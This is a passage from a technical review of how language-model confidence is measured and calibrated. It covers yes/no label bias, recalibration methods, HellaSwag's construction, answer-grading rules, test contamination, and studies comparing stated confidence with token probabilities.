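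A model that leans towards one label is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Suppose a model would be calibrated if its logit for "yes" were not always 1 too high. When the probability of yes should be 0.7, the model gives 0.86, so it is overconfident. When it should be 0.1, the model gives 0.23, so it answers no with a confidence of 0.77 although no is right 90% of the time. When it should be 0.3, the model gives 0.54, so it answers yes and is wrong 70% of the time.

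These errors can cancel out in a calibration test, as errors do across the groups of questions that Manggala and colleagues describe. Suppose a model answers yes to half the questions and no to the other half, always with a confidence of 0.8, and 70% of its yes answers and 90% of its no answers are right. The ECE of its confidence in the chosen answer is 0, because 80% of its answers are right overall. The ECE of its probability of yes is 0.1, because the correct answer is yes for 70% of the questions where that probability is 0.8 and for 10% of those where it is 0.2.

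*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, contains indirect evidence of such a leaning. It tested 30 models under the same conditions, usually with five solved examples in the prompt. For BoolQ, it also edited questions so that the right answer changed, and gave credit only if a model got every version right. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had 55% accuracy on the original questions but only 3.6% on this stricter test. A model that nearly always gives the same label would produce this pattern, because that label is wrong for at least one version of each question.

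### Recalibrating yes-or-no probabilities

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, tried to correct the BoolQ probabilities of the chat model Llama 2 7B. They combined the public training and validation questions, used 20% of them to fit the correction and tested it on the other 10,156. They scored the probability that the answer is yes, so their AUROC measures whether "yes" questions get higher probabilities than "no" questions, rather than whether right answers rank above wrong ones.

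Their method, a Venn–Abers predictor, uses isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve from the model's score to the observed share of yes answers. The curve can never fall as the score rises. For each new question, the method fits the curve twice, once as if the new question's answer were no and once as if it were yes. This gives two probabilities of yes, $p_0$ and $p_1$, which the researchers combine:

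$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

If the two fits give 0.70 and 0.74, the result is 0.71. A wide gap between the two fits means the labelled examples don't determine the probability well.

Without the Venn–Abers predictor, calibration depended heavily on the choice of tokens, the temperature and whether the probabilities were renormalised. Llama 2 has one token for "Yes" at the start of a word and another for the same letters anywhere in a word. With the start-of-word tokens, whole-vocabulary probabilities were best calibrated at a temperature of about 1.8, while probabilities renormalised over "Yes" and "No" were best calibrated at about 33. With the other pair of tokens, the whole-vocabulary probabilities had a high ECE at every temperature. The Venn–Abers predictor had a low ECE for both pairs except at very low temperatures, and the AUROC hardly changed.

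The comparison makes temperature scaling look more fragile than it would be in practice, where one would choose the temperature using the same 2,500 or so labelled questions. But temperature scaling cannot remove a bias towards one label, because dividing the logits for "Yes" and "No" by the same number never changes which is higher. Isotonic regression can remove such a bias because it can map a score of 0.54 to a probability of 0.3.

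In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues tested the small chat model Llama 3.2 3B on BoolQ and TriviaQA.

| Test | Score | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Stated confidence | 78.0% | 90.4% | 0.183 | 0.646 |
| BoolQ | Rescaled sequence probability | 79.0% | 58.7% | 0.203 | 0.673 |
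| TriviaQA | Stated confidence | 50.1% | 68.1% | 0.309 | 0.700 |
| TriviaQA | Rescaled sequence probability | 61.0% | 65.2% | 0.147 | 0.841 |

Stated confidence was too high on average on both tests, but the ECE is larger than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the model must have been underconfident in some bins. The sequence probability's apparent underconfidence on BoolQ is weak evidence about the model, because the researchers rescaled the log probabilities so that the most probable answer in the test got 1 and the least probable 2% got 0. A yes-or-no answer with a probability of 0.6 before rescaling can therefore end up near 0. The rescaling keeps almost all answers in the same order, so the AUROCs remain informative. Both confidence measures ranked answers better on TriviaQA, where lucky guesses are rare.

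### Multiple choice: how HellaSwag selects its wrong endings

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, built 70,000 questions from video captions and articles on the how-to website WikiHow. Each question gives the start of a description and four possible endings. In one, a woman is chasing a dog outside to give it a bath, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

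The right ending is the text that really came next. The researchers produced the wrong ones by a procedure called adversarial filtering:

1. A language model writes many possible endings for each description.
2. The researchers split the questions at random and train a classifier, BERT-Large, on one part to tell human endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, they replace the machine-written endings that the classifier detects easily.
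4. They repeat this with new splits and a newly trained classifier until its accuracy stops falling.

Crowd workers then rated the endings, and the researchers replaced machine-written endings that seemed realistic. People answered 95.6% of the final questions correctly, while BERT-Large reached only 47.3% even after training on HellaSwag. The benchmark therefore contains many wrong endings that BERT in particular scored as likely, which makes it an unusually hard test for BERT and similar models.

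HellaSwag was designed to correct a weakness of *SWAG*, an earlier benchmark that Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had built with weaker models. In SWAG, a model has to choose the right continuation of a situation. After a woman opens the hood of a car, for instance, the right continuation is that she examines the engine. BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on SWAG, but it still reached 74.8% when it saw only the endings, so it could often identify the human-written ending by its style.

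### Models trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSwag

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) used SWAG and HellaSwag to test whether models stay calibrated when the questions change. They trained four small models on SWAG. Two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, had already been pretrained on large amounts of text, unlike DA and ESIM. Each model gives a logit to each question's four possible endings, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

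| Model | SWAG accuracy | SWAG ECE | HellaSwag accuracy | HellaSwag ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 46.8% | 0.060 | 32.5% | 0.404 |
| ESIM | 52.1% | 0.070 | 32.1% | 0.196 |
| BERT | 79.4% | 0.025 | 34.5% | 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 82.5% | 0.018 | 41.7% | 0.119 |

BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated on SWAG but not on HellaSwag, although the task in both is to choose the most plausible continuation. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in calibration between models, since DA and ESIM were about equally accurate on HellaSwag but DA's ECE was twice as high.

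Recalibrating RoBERTa with a temperature chosen on SWAG cut its ECE on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.008, but its ECE on HellaSwag fell only from 0.119 to 0.112. The best temperature was 1.10 for SWAG and 2.77 for HellaSwag.

Label smoothing worked better on HellaSwag. It trains the model to give the right ending a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and to split the rest among the other endings. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.021 on HellaSwag but rose to 0.088 on SWAG. Smoothing probably lowered confidence on both tests, by an amount that happened to be about right for HellaSwag. If so, the low ECE doesn't show that the model got better at detecting unfamiliar questions.

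### Scoring endings or choosing a letter

Researchers can test a generative language model on HellaSwag in two ways. They can list the endings with letters in the prompt and have the model choose a letter, or they can put each ending after the description in a separate prompt and compare the probabilities the model gives the endings. Scoring endings is close to what a model does in pretraining, whereas choosing a letter also requires it to compare the options and connect its choice to a label.

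The method used to choose an answer can make a large difference to accuracy. In HELM, the base model OPT, with 175 billion parameters, got 79.1% on HellaSwag when it scored each ending separately, 54.8% when each ending's probability was divided by its probability without the description, and 30.2% when it chose a letter. The three methods ranked in the same order of accuracy for all six models in this comparison, and calibration error was lowest with plain separate scoring and highest with letters.

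On MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects with four options per question, letters also gave the lowest accuracy for five of the six models. The exception was a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, which did best with letters. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the Anthropic model got 69.6% with letters, while OPT got 30.9%. A model that scores poorly with letters may therefore be able to answer the questions but fail at the format, and its option probabilities are then a poor measure of that ability.

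When endings are long, confidence can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed from geometric means or sequence probabilities. Suppose four endings have 40 tokens each, with an average log-probability per token of −2.0 for the best and −2.2 for the others. The best ending's confidence is then 0.29 with geometric means and 0.999 with sequence probabilities. At an accuracy of 80%, the first would look badly underconfident and the second overconfident.

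HELM's calibration results on HellaSwag show signs of this underconfidence. HELM computed ECE with ten equal-count bins, and the two most accurate models had ECEs of 0.286 (OpenAI's text-davinci-002, with 81.5% accuracy) and 0.341 (a Cohere model, with 81.1%). Overconfidence alone cannot explain values this large, because confidence never exceeds 1 and overconfident bins can therefore add at most the model's error rate to its ECE. The error rate was 0.185 for text-davinci-002, so at least 0.10 of its ECE must have come from underconfident bins. For the Cohere model, the same calculation gives at least 0.15.

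HELM also found that more accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA. Underconfidence would explain the HellaSwag result, because if confidence scores stay low while accuracy rises, the gap between them grows. The result may therefore reflect how confidence was computed more than any effect of model ability.

### Faulty items in HellaSwag

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examined the more than 10,000 questions in HellaSwag's validation set and reported grammar mistakes, nonsensical text and questions answerable without the description. A mistake in a wrong ending can make a question easier, because models give ungrammatical text a low probability, while a mistake in the description or the right ending can make it harder.

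These faults affect what a confidence score measures. If two endings are equally sensible, 0.5 for each is a reasonable judgement, but the answer key marks only one as correct. If three endings are nonsense, high confidence may only show that the model assigns higher probability to well-formed text. The score can then be well calibrated and still be weak evidence of how well the model understands everyday situations.

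### Open answers: TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from about 95,000 questions and answers on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" (dry ice). They also collected documents containing the answers, because they were testing reading comprehension. Calibration studies often leave the documents out, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training.

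TriviaQA answers are scored against a key. In a sample, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, and for these the key also includes aliases, which are other names Wikipedia has for the same thing. For numbers and free text, the key has only one answer. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it matches the key, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For example, "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars" gets 0 under exact match and 0.67 under F1. Because F1 scores can fall between 0 and 1, a researcher has to choose a cut-off for correct answers before computing ECE or AUROC in the usual way.

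Even with aliases, exact match rejects some good answers. Joshi and colleagues checked 100 of an early neural model's answers that exact match had marked wrong. Three were valid answers missing from the key, three were marked against a wrong key, and 12 were partly right. The model's accuracy was about 40%, so the first six correspond to nearly 4% of all questions. If the same share of questions were wrongly marked for a model with a measured accuracy of 90%, they would make up more than a third of its apparent errors.

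Chat models make the problem worse because they often answer in full sentences. Researchers therefore also use containment, which accepts any response that includes the key, or have another model judge whether the answer means the same as the key. The table shows ten invented answers to questions like "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?", where the key is "Egypt". The model states a confidence of 0.8 every time, and the judging model makes no mistakes.

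| Type of answer | Number | Sequence probability | Exact match | Containment | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Egypt" | 5 | 0.9 | Right | Right | Right |
| "It took place in Egypt." | 3 | 0.4 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Libya, close to Egypt" | 1 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Libya" | 1 | 0.7 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

When the judging model grades the answers, accuracy is 80% and the stated confidence looks perfectly calibrated. With exact match, accuracy is 50% and the same confidences look overconfident by 30 points. With containment, accuracy is 90% and they look underconfident by 10 points.

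The correctness rule also changes how well confidence appears to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Sequence probability has an AUROC of 1 under exact match, 0.63 with the judging model and 0.56 under containment. Exact match inflates this figure because a full-sentence answer has a lower sequence probability and cannot match the key, so it partly reflects answer length. The choice of rule alone can therefore make token confidence look better than stated confidence.

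Judging models also make mistakes. If the judge has the same misconception as the model it is grading, it may mark a confident wrong answer as correct and so hide that model's overconfidence.

SciQ contains 13,679 science exam questions, each with one right and three wrong options. Researchers can use it as a multiple-choice test or remove the options and ask for a free-form answer. The two versions can give different calibration results for the same model and questions, because they differ in the chance of guessing correctly and in how answers are graded.

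TruthfulQA has 817 questions and comes in open-ended and multiple-choice versions. Reference answers in the open-ended version are often whole sentences, so exact match would reject almost every response, and the measured calibration depends on whichever judge grades the responses. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are often popular misconceptions.

### Classification and the names of the labels

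In a classification task, the model assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. With sentiment datasets such as SST-2, it classifies the opinion in a text, such as a film review that begins "Enjoyably dumb, sweet, and intermittently hilarious". With inference datasets, it decides whether one statement follows from another. For example, if someone won a gold medal for Belarus, it follows that Belarus won at least one Olympic event. With intent datasets such as Banking77, it sorts customers' messages by what the customer wants.

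Token confidence depends on the names of the classes. When Giovannotti and Gammerman repeated their experiment on film reviews, they used "Pos" and "Neg" as labels because "Positive" and "Negative" were not single tokens. One version of "Neg" was not in the vocabulary either, so its score was always 0, and calibration was worse with that pair of tokens. Intent labels are usually several tokens long. If two labels begin the same way, as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" do, the first token's probability cannot separate them. Using the probability of the whole sequence instead puts longer names at a disadvantage.

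A model can learn the label names and the format from examples in the prompt. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) measured how such examples affected the base model LLaMA-30B. AGNews is a test of classifying news stories by topic, and RTE and CB are inference tests.

| Test | No examples: accuracy | No examples: ECE | One example: accuracy | One example: ECE | Eight examples: accuracy | Eight examples: ECE |
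|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 37.0% | 0.261 | 83.0% | 0.043 | 85.5% | 0.047 |
| SST-2 | 60.7% | 0.083 | 93.0% | 0.163 | 96.4% | 0.080 |
| RTE | 67.2% | 0.023 | 74.2% | 0.051 | 75.2% | 0.058 |
| CB | 50.0% | 0.069 | 69.6% | 0.312 | 79.6% | 0.181 |

One example made the model much more accurate on SST-2 but doubled its ECE to 0.163. Most of this calibration error must be underconfidence, because with an error rate of 7%, overconfident bins can contribute at most 0.07. The example apparently raised the model's accuracy more than its confidence. On AGNews, one example improved both accuracy and calibration, so results from one classification test don't always carry over to another.

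Class frequencies also affect calibration. Suppose a classifier for abusive messages is calibrated on a test in which half the messages are abusive. If only 10% are abusive in real use, and the messages within each class are otherwise similar, a message with a score of 0.8 has only a 31% chance of being abusive. The classifier's ranking of the messages stays the same, but its probabilities for the abusive class are far too high.

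Many classification labels also record opinions, which differ from person to person. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested models on judgements such as how polite or emotionally intense a text is. On emotional intensity, the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.194 for the geometric mean of token probabilities, 0.475 for stated confidence and 0.626 for P(True). Recalibrating with an S-shaped curve fitted to 1,000 labelled examples lowered all three to 0.05 or less.

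The recalibrated scores probably still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Their Brier scores were almost identical, between 0.227 and 0.230. If the original error of P(True) was overconfidence, accuracy was at most 37%. At an accuracy of 36%, assigning every answer a confidence of 36% would also give a Brier score of 0.23.

### High accuracy and leaked questions

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that all the reasoning models it tested scored above 90% on two older benchmarks, MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge. They scored about 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA, which requires combining several facts, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ECE was generally lower where accuracy was higher, whichever prompt the researchers used.

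Such a pattern can arise without any change in how a model's confidence behaves. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang and colleagues consider two models that have the same distribution of confidence on right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. If a model's accuracy is $a$, the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy is then

$$a\mu_1 + (1-a)\mu_0 - a$$

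Suppose a model's mean confidence is 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones. At 50% accuracy, the model is overconfident by 40 points. At 90% it is overconfident by 4 points, and at 97% it is slightly underconfident. Its AUROC is the same in all three cases. A low ECE on a benchmark that a model has almost solved is therefore weak evidence that its confidence would match its accuracy on harder questions.

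*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared many models and found that where they were overconfident, calibration error had little relation to accuracy, except that it could not exceed the error rate. This suggests that much of the apparent improvement in calibration in such settings comes from models giving fewer wrong answers, which lowers that limit.

Hard benchmarks have the opposite effect. Researchers created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, because models were getting near-perfect scores on many existing tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) asked models to state their confidence from 0% to 100% and found low accuracy and high calibration error for every model. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models still had a calibration error above 70% in September 2025. Errors that large are possible only because the models got few questions right.

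Mislabeled questions also matter more when accuracy is high. If five mislabeled questions in 110 is typical of BoolQ, its validation set of about 3,200 questions contains roughly 145. A model with a measured accuracy of 97% would have only about 96 apparent errors, so it would have to agree with some of the wrong labels. An AUROC based on these apparent errors would partly measure how confident the model is when it is right and the label is wrong.

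A model may agree with a mistaken label because it saw that label in training. HELM warned in 2022 that models differ in their exposure to test questions and that little was known about how much this affects results. Some benchmarks carry this risk because they reuse public text. TriviaQA's questions and answers were already on public quiz websites, and many of HellaSwag's right endings are sentences from WikiHow, while its wrong endings were new. A model that has memorised the WikiHow article will give the right ending a high probability regardless of how plausible it is. About three quarters of the BoolQ questions in Giovannotti and Gammerman's study came from the public training set, which developers may have used to train chat models.

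Test questions that leaked into the training data can improve measured calibration as well as accuracy, because memorised answers are usually correct and given with high confidence. On new questions of the same kind, the model's confidence may be just as high but its answers less often correct.

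## Which score tracks correctness better

Studies comparing verbalised confidence with token confidence have reached opposite conclusions about which tracks correctness better. The argument for verbalised confidence applies particularly to chat models. Training with human feedback rewards these models for assigning high probability to answers people prefer, so their token probabilities may no longer match how often they are right. Verbalised confidence might avoid this distortion.

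*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models and concluded that their stated confidences were typically better calibrated than their own probabilities. This is a reason to prefer stated confidence only if the comparison score was a fair stand-in for token probability, the stated numbers ranked answers at least as well, and the result holds when researchers extract token probabilities in other ways.

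### Four guesses against ten samples

Tian and colleagues used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models answered in free text, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. In one version of stated confidence, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess with the highest probability.

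Many chat models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers and grouped those with the same meaning. They used the largest group's share of the samples as the estimated probability of that answer.

In each cell of the table, the first number is for the sampled share and the second is for the four guesses. "Area" means the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, so higher is better.

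| Model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | Area, TriviaQA | Area, SciQ | Area, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 | 0.869 → 0.896 | 0.752 → 0.763 | 0.418 → 0.455 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 | 0.950 → 0.959 | 0.820 → 0.815 | 0.462 → 0.619 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.075 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.432 → 0.372 | 0.915 → 0.814 | 0.786 → 0.667 | 0.418 → 0.377 |
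| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 | 0.882 → 0.890 | 0.762 → 0.711 | 0.319 → 0.473 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 | 0.865 → 0.816 | 0.707 → 0.648 | 0.407 → 0.465 |

Asking for four guesses gave a lower ECE than the sampled share in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test, and for ChatGPT it cut ECE by more than half on every test. Much of this gain came from asking for several guesses. When ChatGPT gave only one guess with a probability, its ECE was 0.068 on TriviaQA, but it was 0.234 on SciQ and 0.389 on TruthfulQA, not far below the ECE of the sampled share on those two tests. For both Claude models on SciQ, the probability stated with a single guess was worse calibrated than the sampled share.

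The sampled share measures consistency confidence, not token confidence. It counts different wordings of an answer together, while a sequence probability covers only one wording. With ten samples, it can only change in steps of 0.1. It is also hard to recalibrate. Tian and colleagues used temperature scaling, which raises each probability to a power and then renormalises. An answer that appears in all ten samples keeps a confidence of 1 at any temperature, whereas a token probability of 0.97 could be lowered. A model can repeat a popular misconception in all ten samples, which may be part of the reason ChatGPT's sampled shares still had an ECE of 0.317 on TruthfulQA after scaling.

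Ranking improved much less consistently than calibration, with the area rising in eight of the 15 combinations and falling in seven. On TriviaQA it fell from 0.915 to 0.814 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.816 for Llama 2. The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, and the two methods can select different answers, so some of the drop may come from more wrong answers. The Brier score after temperature scaling also varied by test. Four guesses gave a worse score than sampled shares for all five models on TriviaQA, though only by 0.002 for ChatGPT, and a better score for all five on TruthfulQA.

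### Studies that favour token probabilities

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* They prompted four chat models to give a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". For the token score, they averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens under the same prompt and used a threshold to convert the average into the same two verdicts. They chose the threshold that worked best on a labelled fifth of the questions. They measured the share of answers for which each method's verdict matched correctness.

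The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and from a set about celebrities' families. Models can name a celebrity's parent more often than they can name a child of that parent, because texts mention the celebrity more often than the parent. As a baseline, the table includes the score for giving the same verdict every time, which follows from each model's accuracy.

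| Model | Questions | Same verdict every time | Stated verdict | Token verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.704 | 0.451 | 0.725 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Natural Questions | 0.598 | 0.518 | 0.655 |
| ChatGPT | Natural Questions | 0.577 | 0.525 | 0.674 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Name a parent | 0.548 | 0.642 | 0.685 |
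| ChatGPT | Name a parent | 0.578 | 0.620 | 0.767 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Name a child | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.859 |
| ChatGPT | Name a child | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.882 |

The token verdict was better in every row, and its lead was larger on the less common questions about children. But calling every answer to those questions uncertain would have scored nearly as well, being right 87% of the time, because ChatGPT named a child correctly only 13% of the time. The fitted threshold marked 93% of its answers as uncertain. The stated verdict was made without labelled examples that could have shown the questions were hard.

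Ni and colleagues also computed the Spearman rank correlation between each score and correctness, a measure that needs no threshold. The token score had the higher correlation in six of the eight cases, including 0.58 against 0.18 for stated confidence with ChatGPT on parents. On children, the token score was slightly lower for GPT-3.5 Instruct (0.41 against 0.44) and slightly higher for ChatGPT (0.42 against 0.37). The token score therefore usually ranked answers better, but its advantage on uncommon questions came largely from the threshold.

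Xiong and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on GPT-3, and token probabilities again ranked answers slightly better. Their most useful token score used only the tokens that express the result, such as "35" at the end of a solution. When the prompt asked for several guesses, this score's AUROC averaged 0.625 over five sets of questions, against 0.542 for stated confidence. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the averages were 0.554 and 0.503.

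In that comparison, the way the researchers combined the token probabilities affected which score was better calibrated. On GSM8K with several guesses, GPT-3 got 11.5% of the problems right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.774. The sequence probability had an ECE of 0.077 and the geometric mean had one of 0.724, although these two scores ranked the answers almost equally well. The sequence probability's ECE was low because both the probability and the accuracy were low. With reasoning, the sequence probability of the long response was practically zero, so its ECE equalled the model's accuracy on four of the five datasets.

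Two studies also appear to conflict over agreement between samples. Tian and colleagues found it worse calibrated than stated confidence, while Xiong and colleagues found that it beat a single number stated after reasoning. But agreement was clearly better than the confidence GPT-3.5 stated with several guesses only at ranking (AUROC), not at calibration (ECE). Both studies are therefore compatible with the view that asking for several guesses helps calibration most and repeated sampling helps ranking most.

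### An order that changes with the model

Yang and colleagues tested stated confidence and P(True) on three newer open models using the same procedure. Both prompts contained only the question, so each score was a prediction of the model's chance of answering correctly, which the researchers estimated from 100 samples. The results don't show which score is better for judging a particular answer.

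The table gives results for TriviaQA. The recalibrated scores use isotonic regression fitted to labelled questions. The rank correlation is 1 if the score puts the questions in the same order as the model's true success rates.

| Model | Score | Brier score | Brier score, recalibrated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Stated | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.34 |
| Olmo-3-7B | P(True) | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.39 |
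| Qwen3-8B | Stated | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 0.325 | 0.148 | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Stated | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | P(True) | 0.244 | 0.142 | 0.26 |

On the uncorrected Brier score, P(True) was better for Olmo and stated confidence was better for the other two. For Qwen, stated confidence led because of the scale of the scores. Qwen's P(True) had a worse Brier score than random numbers would (0.287), but it ranked the questions better than stated confidence did and came out ahead after recalibration. The same split occurred beyond TriviaQA. Qwen's stated confidence had the lower Brier score on all seven tests, but P(True) had the higher rank correlation on six.

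For gpt-oss-20b, however, stated confidence was clearly better by every measure in the table, possibly because this model, unlike the other two, generated a full response before its yes or no in the P(True) test. If it had already settled on yes or no in that response, the probability of "Yes" would have reflected little uncertainty.

Using agreement between ten samples as the confidence score gave a Brier score of 0.112 for Olmo, 0.130 for Qwen and 0.138 for gpt-oss-20b. This was better than both uncorrected scores for Olmo and Qwen, but not better than stated confidence for gpt-oss-20b. The method requires generating ten full responses per question.

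### The same answers in different scoring contexts

Kim and Kang studied how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring context. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, for a total of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. None of the questions included answer options.

Using the single-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues, each model answered once with a guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers kept the answer, stated confidence and correctness mark fixed, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities in three contexts. In the first, the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:". The second was the same, except that "Answer:" came at the start of the model's reply. In the third, the answer followed the full prompt that had produced it and the word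 "Guess:".

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token confidence, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 | 0.511 |
| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |

A researcher using the bare question would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers far better than token confidence, but one using the original prompt would conclude the reverse. Token AUROC was higher with the original prompt in all 20 combinations, so the context changed the order of the scores, not just their level.

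Token confidence has almost the same average ECE with the bare question as with the original prompt, but it is usually too low with the bare question and too high with the original prompt. After the bare question, mean token confidence was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, the mean was 0.732, and confidence was above accuracy in all 20. Which context gave better calibration therefore depended on the model's accuracy. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

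Replacing the bare question with the original prompt changed the gap in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the gap with the bare question (0.304). For AUROC, the change was 0.189 and the gap with the bare question was 0.145. Under each measure, the better score switched in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only switches where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. Without that condition, the AUROC count rises to 13.

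### The instruction that makes the difference

Kim and Kang then added the parts of the original prompt one at a time, scoring the same answers at each step. The table gives the average AUROC and token confidence. Every reply began with "Guess:".

| Text before the answer | AUROC | Mean token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.719 | 0.582 |
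| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Full prompt | 0.757 | 0.732 |

The largest gain came from telling the model to give only a short guess, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence. The probability that it opens with "Baikal" instead of "The deepest lake" then mostly reflects the expected style of the reply, and only partly whether Baikal is right. Asking for a short guess removes much of this variation in style.

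Asking for a probability raised token confidence but barely changed the ranking. Reporting only that a baseline prompt did not ask for confidence is therefore not enough. Neither the bare question nor the short-guess instruction asked for it, but the short-guess instruction gave results much closer to those of the original prompt, and which score was better did not change in a statistically clear way between those two prompts.

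An answer also gets extra probability under the prompt that produced it, because greedy decoding selects tokens that are likely in that context. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers using the short-guess instruction. The two sets had nearly the same token confidence when scored after the bare question, but when scored after the original prompt, the answers it had produced averaged 0.187 higher than the second set.

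The second set of answers had its highest token AUROC, 0.775, in the prompt that produced it, compared with 0.730 in the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question. This suggests that the original prompt does more than make its own answers look better. For a system that scores its own answers, the prompt that generated them is the natural place to read token confidence, and it is also where that confidence best ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

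The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. In base models it was about half as large under ECE, and token AUROC rose in only nine of 20 combinations. When the SciQ and MMLU questions had lettered options, the score with the higher AUROC never changed. The ECE shift was also small for four of the five models, but was 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on SciQ. Lettered options fix the wording of the answer, and the short prompt in this test already asked for only a letter, so most of the variation in style was absent.

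### When the model rates a supplied answer

Kim and Kang also inserted answers of their own choice after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. Answers taken from unrelated questions received 0.183 on average, so the models' confidence did depend on the answer's content. The models were much worse at telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question, and gave the right answer only 0.056 more. The right answer received higher confidence in 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 55% of the time.

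That is far below the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers. Part of the difference may come from the selection of questions, since the models correctly answered only about a quarter of those with a plausible wrong answer. But the two tests also measure different things. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a score that is lower on hard questions can do well even if it doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

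The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, models gave the main reference answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alias in the answer key, although both count as correct. They gave the alias slightly less confidence than a plausible wrong answer. On questions they had got wrong, models gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. They weren't told who had written the answers, so this may come from agreeing with the content rather than recognising their own work.

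### Disagreements that measurement explains, and those it doesn't

The scoring context helps reconcile the earlier studies. Ni and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues read token probabilities under the prompts that produced the answers, the setting in which Kim and Kang found that token confidence ranks answers best. Tian and colleagues used no token probabilities in their main comparison, and their clearest gains were in ECE. Stated confidence with four guesses can therefore be better calibrated than sampled shares while token confidence ranks answers better than a single stated number.

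Models differ even under the same procedure, as shown by the opposite results for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and the gap between Claude 1 and Claude 2 in the 2023 tests. With the same single-guess prompt, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.23 over three tests, against 0.43 for the small models in Kim and Kang's study. The two studies marked answers differently and used some different questions, but small models may also be worse at stating confidence.

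The strongest results for token confidence may not hold for models that reason before they answer, which Kim and Kang did not test. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reports that stated confidence was better calibrated in these models than in their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test.

### What a fair comparison must report

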